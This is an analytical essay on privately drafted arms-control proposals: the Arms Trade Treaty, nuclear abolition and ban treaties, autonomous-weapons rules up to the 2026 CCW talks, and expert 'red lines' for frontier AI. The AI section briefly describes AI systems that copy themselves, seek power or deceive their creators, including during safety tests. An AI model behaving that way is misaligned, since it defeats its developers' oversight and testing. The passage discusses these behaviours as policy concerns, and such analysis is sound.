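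Suppose an exporter sees a 40 per cent chance that a buyer's police will turn its rifles on peaceful protesters. Article 6 does not apply, because the exporter does not know that they will. Three governments could then use different tests while each claiming to apply the same sentence on "overriding" risk. New Zealand reads "overriding" as "substantial" and would presumably refuse the sale. Switzerland has proposed asking whether the abuse is more likely than not, so it could approve the sale. On the American reading, the answer depends on how useful the rifles are for security.

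Other parts of the NGO text survived better. The treaty forbids transfers that break UN embargoes or a state's other treaties, as the second principle did, and it requires annual reports. Its export test covers terrorism and organized crime but omits harm to a poor country's development, which the principles had listed as a reason to refuse. Negotiators also added a duty, absent from the principles, to consider the risk of violence against women and children, although an exporter that finds such a risk does not always have to refuse.

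More than 110 states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty, including China in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia did not sign. Britain and France are members, but both kept supplying arms to Saudi Arabia while its aircraft were bombing Yemen, and insisted that they were within the rules. Small Arms Survey concluded that the compromises had left few unqualified legal obligations. The NGOs' influence on the text is clearer than in any earlier case in this history, but governments kept the power to decide each sale.

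### A detailed plan to abolish nuclear weapons

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a duty to pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. Lawyers, scientists and physicians in three international networks drafted a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention to show what that conclusion might look like, and finished it in 1997. Costa Rica had it circulated as a UN document that year, and did so again with Malaysia after the drafters revised the text in 2007.

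The drafters modelled their text on the treaty against chemical weapons and, like Clark and Sohn in 1958, tried to answer every question in advance. Nuclear-armed states would first declare their weapons and take them off alert, then separate the warheads from the missiles. The suggested limits after five years were 1,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia and 100 each for Britain, France and China. After ten years these limits would fall to 50 each for the first two countries and 10 each for the other three, and after fifteen years no country would have any warheads. A new international agency would carry out inspections, and people who reported their own government's violations would have legal protection.

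This answered the common complaint that abolition was only a slogan. In 2008 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, urged governments to consider negotiating such a convention and mentioned the model. Two years later the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including five nuclear powers, took note of his proposal in their final document. Taking note did not commit them to anything, and no negotiation followed.

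Physicians from one of the three drafting networks founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007 to seek a convention of this kind. Norway's government was among its funders. In the early 2010s, ICAN began calling for a short treaty banning nuclear weapons instead.

The campaigners had practical reasons. A timetable for dismantling warheads is pointless unless the countries that have them take part, so those countries could stop the project by staying away. They could also block it in the usual forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and had produced no treaty since the test ban of 1996. Outsiders also could not settle the technical articles, because an inspector has to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design, and working out how requires help from people who build warheads.

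A treaty that only prohibits the weapons needs none of this. States without nuclear weapons can write it, vote on it and bring it into force among themselves. The landmine treaty had shown that a majority of states could go ahead without the others. Supporters hoped that a ban would later shift opinion in the countries that stayed out, as the landmine ban seemed to have done in the United States.

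The nuclear ban treaty grew out of conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, where doctors and relief agencies described what a nuclear explosion would do to a city and how little help anyone could bring. At the end of 2016 the General Assembly voted to open negotiations in 2017, under rules that let a majority decide. Elayne Whyte Gómez, the Costa Rican ambassador, chaired them and wrote the first draft. Costa Rica, which has no army, had already promoted the laureates' code, the arms trade resolution and the model convention.

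### The prohibition of 2017

On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member there, voted against. Its government had attended largely because a citizens' petition and the Dutch parliament had pushed it to, and it then voted as an ally of the United States.

The treaty has twenty articles. Members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another country to station them on their territory. They also may not help anyone else do any of these things. They must assist people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

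The treaty gives few details about disarmament itself. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join, or join and then destroy them on an agreed timetable. In the second case a "competent international authority" will verify the destruction, but the treaty does not name one or describe how it would operate. Critics also complained that members without nuclear weapons have to accept only basic nuclear inspections, although stricter ones had been available since the late 1990s. Most of the model convention had dealt with these matters.

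Like Gromyko's draft of 1946, the 2017 treaty put a ban before a system of control. But the states that wrote the treaty, unlike the Soviet Union, had no secret bomb programmes to hide, and they did not ask others to give up weapons in exchange for their own promises. It was reasonable for them to leave verification until a nuclear-armed state wanted to join, but such a state would face a second negotiation before it knew what it was agreeing to.

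Members have begun to fill the gap. In 2022 they gave new members at most ten years to destroy their arsenals. They also want a way to verify disarmament, which was one of the main subjects at the treaty's first review conference, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. They are gradually returning to the work that lawyers and scientists did in 1997.

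UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty had 75 members and 26 further signatories when that conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. Membership had grown from the 73 the United Nations counted in February 2025, but was still well short of the 122 states that voted for the text. Delegates hoped to agree on an action plan for the next five years. The conference was due to end on 4 December. That morning, ICAN was still advertising a live broadcast of the session and had reported no outcome.

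### Stigma and money

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) points out, and neither has any NATO country. The objection is that the treaty has not removed any warheads, because its members have none. This objection is stronger here than it was for the landmine treaty, because many countries that signed in Ottawa did have mines and destroyed them.

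ICAN and the member governments reply that the treaty was meant to work indirectly. They hope that making nuclear weapons illegal for a growing number of countries will make them shameful for the rest, and lead parliaments in allied countries to question their countries' reliance on these weapons. In March 2025 the members declared that nuclear deterrence rests on "the very existence of nuclear risk", which threatens everyone's survival, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025). The Italian article called the declaration the strongest condemnation of deterrence by any multinational forum.

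There is little sign that the declaration influenced the governments it was aimed at. That spring, European members of NATO were discussing whether to rely on French nuclear weapons, and some people wanted new European ones. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and the president of the General Assembly told the review conference that he expected the world's arsenal to grow. Arsenals might be growing faster without the ban treaty, but nobody has shown this.

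The financial argument is more concrete. Many banks and pension funds will not invest in weapons that a treaty has banned, so a ban can raise costs even for companies in countries that never signed. This has happened with cluster bombs, which a group of states banned in 2008 after leaving the same consensus forum. Although the United States was outside the treaty, Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016 and blamed falling orders and the political climate. In January 2018, six months after the nuclear vote, ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society at home and abroad.

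But Textron depended on foreign customers, and politics had made those sales difficult. A company that builds nuclear missiles usually has one customer, its own government, which regards the missiles as essential and can pay whatever they cost. If some investors sell their shares, others will buy them. Divestment may embarrass such a company and perhaps slightly raise its borrowing costs, but it seems unlikely to lead a government to give up a weapon it thinks prevents invasion.

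## Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. An anti-personnel mine is a crude example, because nobody decides whom it will hit. Newer weapons, many of which can fly, use cameras, radar and software instead of a pressure plate. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

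The definition excludes many of the systems that newspapers call killer robots. A drone is not autonomous if a distant pilot picks the target and fires, and neither is software that recommends targets to an officer who then orders the strike. But the definition covers some old and fairly uncontroversial machines, such as the American Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Private drafters have spent more than fifteen years looking for a rule that would permit the Phalanx but forbid machines that seek out and attack people.

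### The Berlin statement

Four academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield in September 2009. They wanted governments to start discussing arms control for military robots, and wrote in ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) that machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

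A year later they held a workshop in Berlin. According to Suter's *Arms Control for Robots*, the organizers planned to invite most of the scholars who had written about armed unmanned vehicles, along with some military researchers, the Red Cross and a few politicians. This was a Pugwash-style expert group, but it did not wait for unanimity. In October 2010 a majority voted for a statement, and 21 people signed it. Others disagreed with the details or the ethics, and some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for.

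The signatories wanted to ban autonomous robot weapons and robotic weapons in space. They also wanted to keep nuclear weapons off new kinds of robots, whether autonomous or remote-controlled. (Human control over nuclear launch later became a separate principle.) They wanted at least one person to be legally accountable for each decision to use force. They allowed exceptions where automation was long established or protected people from immediate threats. These exceptions would probably cover the Phalanx.

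The signatories proposed different limits for remote-controlled weapons, with ceilings on their numbers, range, payload and endurance, and a minimum size. These resemble the limits in a missile treaty, and inspectors could check several of them by counting and measuring. It is much harder to check whether a human decides to fire, because the same drone can run software that requires a human decision or software that does not. The signatories called their rule about human decisions "verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it. Later campaigners kept that rule but dropped the ceilings.

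### The Key Elements of a treaty

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in April 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*. Human Rights Watch was a leading member, and about 180 organizations eventually joined. Also in 2013, Article 36, a small British disarmament group, began calling for "meaningful human control" over attacks. The phrase caught on because it let diplomats discuss what a weapon's user knows and can do without first settling how intelligent a machine must be to count as autonomous.

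By March 2019 the phrase "meaningful human control" was part of the campaign's main demand. In its *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019), the campaign asked governments for a treaty prohibiting weapons that can select and engage targets without such control. Like Forsberg's freeze, this is a one-sentence principle, and a negotiator would immediately ask how much control is meaningful.

Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, and her students wrote *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The proposed treaty would cover every weapon that uses sensors to determine what it attacks. Most of these weapons would remain legal, but governments would have to assess them all. The treaty would impose three kinds of obligation.

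The first is a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It applies to conduct rather than to a particular technology, so it would still cover inventions nobody foresaw in 2019. It would also apply to the police, who are mostly outside the laws of war.

The proposed treaty would also prohibit developing, making or using two kinds of weapons that are unacceptable by design. The first is systems that nobody can meaningfully control, for instance because machine learning has made them too complex for their users to understand. The second is systems that target people, even under human control. Such a machine would have to recognize a person by weight, heat or sound, and Docherty considers killing on that basis an affront to human dignity. In November 2019 the campaign wrote only that a treaty "could" include this second ban. Three months later Docherty (2020),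 answering questions about the *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, described it as part of the proposal.

The positive duties cover all other weapons that select their own targets. Suppose a commander checks at noon that no civilians are near some enemy tanks, then launches a drone that will circle over a hundred square kilometres for six hours and attack any tank it detects. By evening, refugees may have camped beside the tanks, and his check is out of date. If the drone can search only one valley for twenty minutes, what he knew at noon is probably still true when it strikes. A treaty could therefore limit the time and area of an attack. It could also require that the operator understand the weapon, that the weapon behave predictably, and that somebody be able to call off the attack. The campaign proposed no figures and wrote that none of these conditions would be enough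 alone.

Docherty also defended the wording. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its own military rules, but she objected that judgment is only thinking. An officer may judge wisely before the launch and then have no means of acting when circumstances change. She replied to those who found "meaningful" too vague that international law already relies on phrases such as "effective control". The comparison is fair, but courts defined those phrases over many years of cases, and arms treaties seldom come before a court.

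The Key Elements fall between a set of principles and a draft treaty. They set out the structure of the obligations but cover verification, reporting and entry into force in a single paragraph. Docherty presented them to governments on 2 April 2020 at an online forum organized by Germany, according to Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic.

### Eleven principles without a prohibition

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that landmine campaigners had left for the Ottawa process because it required consensus. In November 2019, the same month the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots finished its Key Elements, the CCW's member governments adopted eleven guiding principles.

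The eleven principles confirmed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because nobody can pass accountability to a machine. They also said that governments should review new weapons for legality and protect them from hackers and terrorists, without holding back civilian technology. None of them prohibited anything. They described the human role as "human-machine interaction", whose quality and extent should depend on "a range of factors". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) told governments that it wanted the word "control" instead. The last principle called the convention an appropriate place to address the issue, which suited any government that wanted to keep its veto.

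The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted its own position in 2021, which its president, Peter Maurer, presented in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. Like the campaign, it called for two bans and a set of limits. It asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people, and to restrict the others by type of target, duration, area and situation. The two proposals would probably outlaw much the same weapons, but the Red Cross relied less on the disputed phrase. A military lawyer may find it easier to test whether a weapon's effects are predictable than whether control over it is meaningful.

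The governments' five-yearly review conference in December 2021 adopted neither proposal. About 40 countries had called for new law by then. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States suggested spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. The conference settled on ten more days of talks in 2022.

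### The text of September 2026

In 2023 the member governments told a group of governmental experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years and kept revising a common draft. Governments wrote the draft, but much of its vocabulary came from private drafters.

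By December 2025, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term "judgement" with the campaign's term "control". It also required states not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully.

The experts adopted a final version by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after a last round of cuts. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for removing references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability and reliability (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign, told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours" (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

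The definition fared rather well. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said for the record that it depends on what a weapon is capable of doing, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Landmine campaigners had fought over the word "primarily" for the same reason. In den Bosch also explained that if an officer picks out a particular formation of tanks and sends a drone after it, the officer has chosen the targets, but if the officer sends the drone after tanks in general and it selects which ones to attack, it is an autonomous weapon.

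| Private proposal | Private text | In the experts' text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the weapon by its ability to select and attack targets | Key Elements | Yes |
| A person is accountable for each use of force | Berlin statement | Measures on responsibility and accountability |
| Meaningful human control | Key Elements | Control and human judgment, as needed to comply with the law of armed conflict |
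| Predictable and reliable weapons | Key Elements | Both words cut; users must be able to understand the weapon's likely effects |
| Rules for development as well as use | Berlin statement, Key Elements | References to design and development cut |
| Ban on targeting people | Key Elements, Red Cross | No |
| Ceilings on remote-controlled weapons | Berlin statement | No |

The campaign's main success is the word "control" in a text that both the United States and Russia accepted. But just before the text was adopted, Türkiye declared that the word created no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant human control of a weapon, and it joined the consensus on that understanding.

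### The review conference of November 2026

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate for the negotiations, and the Red Cross also wanted the rules drafted within a year.

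About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and that diplomats then argued for hours over a few words. The talks were due to end on Friday, 20 November, but went on until after four the next morning.

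The governments agreed that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument and then make recommendations on its legal nature, which might or might not be a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that it chose the word "develop" because some delegations had refused "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) nevertheless reported that the countries had agreed to open formal negotiations.

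Thöni called the result a significant achievement. So did Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, though she conceded that it could be seen as either a partial success or a partial failure. She stressed that the way was "still open" to a binding treaty, which Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted finished by the end of 2026. She also regretted that procedural disputes had left no time to review how governments were applying the convention's existing rules. The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, complained of a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law found the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

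The diplomat's verdict seems about right. In 2021 the governments agreed only to consider proposals, and now they have agreed to produce an instrument. But the experts' recommendation on whether it should be legally binding will presumably need consensus too, so the same governments can refuse again in 2028.

### Whether existing law is enough

The objectors accept that autonomous weapons must comply with the law. Russia's delegate set out their case at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions in advance. He expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war. He also agreed that humans must control them, but said each state should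 decide how. The United States has likewise preferred a non-binding text, which it said in 2021 would help clarify what the law requires.

Much of this is correct. Whatever weapon it uses, an army must already distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The experts' draft of December 2025 prohibited attacking civilians with autonomous weapons, but attacking civilians is already a crime with any weapon. The claim about reducing harm may also be true, since a machine does not panic or take revenge, but it is hard to check because public information often does not show whether a person approved a particular strike.

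Docherty replies that the people who wrote these rules had human soldiers in mind and never imagined a weapon that picks its own targets. In the circling drone example, existing law requires the commander to take feasible precautions but does not specify whether six hours is too long. His government can decide that privately, and a rival government can decide differently. Austria warned the September meeting about such differing national interpretations. A treaty could at least set the same limit for both governments.

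The ban on targeting people would outlaw even a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier, so it has little to do with gaps in existing law. A government that cares only about reducing civilian deaths could reasonably reject the ban. Better evidence about accuracy would not settle its disagreement with a government that shares the campaign's view of human dignity and would want the ban however accurate the machines became.

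### Control over the last 500 metres

Nearly every government says humans should stay in control, which makes governments appear to agree more than they do. Russia can support human control while leaving its form to each army. Türkiye can support it as a description of existing duties. Austria and the campaign take it to mean a new legal limit. The three governments could sign a sentence on human control, as Zorin and McCloy signed their principles in 1961, and still disagree about whether a given weapon was legal.

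Many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Jamming can cut the radio link to the pilot, but a drone that steers itself will still arrive. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the distance in 18 seconds. If the pilot chose the vehicle and the software only follows it, then under In den Bosch's reading the pilot chose the target. If the software may switch to another vehicle, the drone is probably an autonomous weapon. The two drones might differ by one software update. A rule that somebody must always be able to call off the attack would forbid both when the link is jammed, and neither army is likely to give up a drone that works under jamming.

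Some weapons can apparently now strike without a human making the final decision. Common Dreams cites a *New York Times* report that Russia is testing and using such drones, and adds that one hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Activists told Africanews that such weapons had been used in some places but not yet widely. Drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties recorded in Sudan in the first half of 2026, but that share includes strikes by drones that a pilot controlled throughout, so it does not measure the harm done by autonomous weapons.

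Military use of autonomous weapons gives campaigners real victims to point to, which they lacked in 2010, but it also gives armies something to lose from restrictions. Being at war does not by itself determine a government's position, however. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, relying on the *Guardian*, reported that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

### The consensus rule and the way round it

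The consensus rule is the simplest explanation for the lack of a treaty, since a majority vote in Geneva would have produced a negotiating mandate. In September 2026, 70 of the convention's 128 members said they were ready to negotiate, and by November around 100 countries were in favour. At the UN General Assembly in October, 163 countries voted for a committee resolution calling for an instrument. Voting for a resolution commits a country to little, however, and some of the 163 might not sign a treaty that banned weapons they wanted to buy.

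The supporters could have left, as the landmine campaigners did, and the rule does not explain why they stayed. Human Rights Watch recommended leaving in 2021, and some observers and former military officers repeated the advice after the November conference. Russia says that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and Britain calls the convention uniquely suited to the work.

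The supporters' best reason for staying is that the countries making the most advanced weapons are taking part. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would bind few of the armies that worry campaigners most. It might still create a stigma, as the landmine ban did, but mines are easy to recognize, whereas an investigator may not be able to tell after a strike whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Another difficulty, according to Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a private group that campaigns on AI, is that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build simple autonomous weapons.

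The supporters are also preparing outside the convention. On 23 September 2026 Hehir's institute sponsored a forum in New York with the Red Cross and six governments, including Austria, Brazil and Nigeria, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). Nakamitsu told the audience that the experts' text was "not the ceiling, it is the floor". If the talks fail in 2028, supporters could take a text to the General Assembly and pass it by vote, as others did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. They would then have to choose between restoring what Russia and the United States had removed and keeping the weaker wording in the hope that those two governments would eventually join.

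## Principles for AI written by expert groups

Scientists have been writing principles for frontier AI since 2023. Their task is harder than that of campaigners against autonomous weapons, who could target a kind of machine, because the same AI model that helps a student fix a program may also help a thief break into a bank. Most of these scientists have therefore proposed red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of a technology that an agreement would forbid outright. Some have left even the choice of red lines to governments.

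### Chinese and Western scientists

In October 2023 four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), clearly modeled on Pugwash. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The others were Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. After a first meeting in England, the group met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

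The Safe AI Forum organizes the dialogues. It is a non-profit that began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and became independent in 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

In Beijing in 2024 the participants agreed on a list of red lines. Gardels summarizes it in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* as a ban on developing systems that can replicate or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Some of these behaviors are much easier to test for than others. A laboratory can put a model on an isolated network and see whether it can copy itself to another machine. Deception is harder to test for because a model that deceives its makers may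 well do so during the test.

Later that year, in Venice, the group described how governments might apply the list. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that show a model may be close to a red line. Suppose a model needs to complete ten steps to copy itself to an outside server, and regulators set the threshold at five. A model that completes three steps would need only limited testing, but if a model completes seven, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low. The state could also forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved the safety case.

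The Venice participants also wanted an international body of national safety authorities to make sure that states registered advanced models. Governments might eventually close their markets to those who broke the common standards. The participants wanted safety research funds that would grow to a third of all AI research and development, and they named states, philanthropists and companies as donors without saying how much each should give. Their text is the most detailed in this section, about halfway between principles and a draft treaty. But it gives no figures for the thresholds or for an acceptable probability of harm, so governments would have to set both.

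The London meeting, held at the Royal Society in April 2026, focused more narrowly on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse (Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026). The participants warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill and no government backing would be capable of some cyberattacks that now require a state, which is a testable prediction, unlike most statements in documents of this kind.

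It is hard to tell how much governments have used the statements. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had drawn on them for policies and regulations. He named no regulation and was praising a project he had helped to found, so his claim deserves the same caution as Millionshchikov's list of Pugwash successes. The Center for International Security and Strategy, a policy institute at Tsinghua, mentions IDAIS among the places where experts have already discussed many of the technical questions, and considers the remaining obstacle mostly political. This shows that Chinese policy specialists follow the dialogues, but not that the dialogues changed any policy.

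### A call for red lines that does not choose them

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organized the call. More than 200 people and 70 organizations had signed it at launch, according to the campaign's launch notice, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By July 2026 the signatories had grown to more than 300 people and 90 organizations, according to the campaign's website, which names no funder. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

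The signatories asked governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that would be in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. In notes on the website, the organizers add that a treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. They do not say what should be on the list. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* said that the details they had left to governments were "kinda the hard part".

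The organizers answer that scientists and diplomats have to work out the definitions together. They give examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on systems that nobody can switch off, but say the campaign does not endorse any specific red line. They also argue that red lines are the least that states can agree on, so even rivals should be able to agree on them.

Leaving the details to governments is a defensible tactic, and the campaigners for an arms trade treaty did something similar when they turned their draft convention back into principles. But they still had a complete text to fall back on, and even Forsberg's one-sentence freeze specified what had to stop. A minister could sign the Global Call without knowing whether her country's plans would violate it. The organizers' examples suggest why a definite list might have lost them signatures. One is a ban on systems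 that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. An engineer at a company that hopes to automate its research would want to know who gives the authorization and whether giving it once is enough.

The organizers report that they held six workshops in five countries in six months, and that the same six dangers came up "independently" at each: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But people who accept an invitation to a workshop on AI red lines have probably read the call, and the organizers offer most of these dangers as examples. Agreeing that hacking is a danger also does not settle which hacking tools to forbid.

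The deadline was unrealistic from the start. Under the organizers' own timetable, governments would only have begun negotiating by the end of 2026, through either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers. The arms trade campaigners needed more than six years to get from their first resolution to a treaty.

By July 2026 the campaign had no resolution or ministerial statement to report. In September six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety, but it is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In November the governments discussing autonomous weapons, one of the organizers' examples, postponed the question of legal force until 2028. The campaign has almost certainly missed its deadline, since even a treaty signed in December would need ratification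 and inspectors.

Transformer predicted at the launch that American opposition would keep the call from achieving much. Other governments may not be very eager either. Before an international AI meeting in summer 2026, the organizers consulted governments, companies and civil society for six months. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most of the others put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

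### Two meetings at Asilomar

Scientists remember Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, for a meeting in February 1975. Biologists had recently learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford had asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. At the meeting, about 140 people, mostly biologists, agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater. For riskier experiments they wanted more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and they agreed to defer the most dangerous experiments.

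The next year the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned this advice into rules for the researchers it funded. The scientists at Asilomar did the experiments themselves, so they could stop them, and one agency funded enough of the research to discipline anyone who did not. The organizers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from universities, think tanks, governments, American national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar on 8 and 9 April 2026. Half the agenda was about biological weapons. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) explains that the organizers wanted restraint before AI permanently changed nuclear and biological security, and that the existing treaties were moving too slowly. At that spring's review of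 the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed everything about AI from the draft but still failed to agree on a final document.

In June the meeting's secretariat published seven principles. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, say in essence that:

- AI must strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
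- Decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control.
- Governments must manage AI so that it hinders the spread of these weapons and does not make nuclear crises more dangerous.
- AI developers must assess what their systems can do before releasing them, and accept stronger oversight as the risks grow.
- Inspectors who use AI must still be able to explain their findings and answer for them.
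- Countries everywhere must share in the benefits of AI.
- Nobody may use AI to spread realistic falsehoods about these weapons or to attack nuclear and biological facilities.

The secretariat's five members adopted the 2026 principles themselves, "on the basis of deliberations" among the participants, so sending someone to Asilomar did not commit a company to them. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed the need for an ongoing process, which is much weaker than endorsing the principles. They do not name the companies or the states. Unlike the biologists of 1975, who could restrain their own work, the five secretariat members are arms-control specialists who do not run AI laboratories.

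Shaw and colleagues themselves raise the problem of narrow membership. They write that a process dominated by powerful Western states and their richest companies "would lack legitimacy" and would probably repeat old inequalities from nuclear and biological governance. To address this, they intend to invite a wider group to the next meeting, which they are planning for April 2027 with the UN's disarmament research institute and a laboratory at Berkeley.

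### The Rome Declaration

Three months after Asilomar, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly met at the papal summer residence outside Rome, with Pugwash among the organizers. According to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), more than 200 people came, including laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that over a dozen laureates signed the resulting declaration in Rome on 16 July.

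The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) has six principles, which cover the AI and nuclear arms races, the responsible development, use and governance of AI, responsible leadership, and nuclear disarmament. Much of the text is too general for anyone to oppose, but a few demands are more specific. The declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It also calls on governments to forbid fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless somebody can monitor and halt it. Finally, it calls for shared verification so that countries and companies can slow frontier AI down together.

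The word "reckless" is a serious weakness. Every government believes it is being careful, so a ban on reckless integration forbids nothing until somebody defines the word. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, speakers repeatedly raised the related difficulty of defining meaningful human control, a phrase the declaration also leaves undefined.

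The sixth principle may also make the declaration harder to sponsor. It calls for negotiations to eliminate all nuclear weapons within an agreed time and for stronger support of the 2017 ban treaty's norms. A nuclear-armed government might accept a rule about AI that it already follows, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty.

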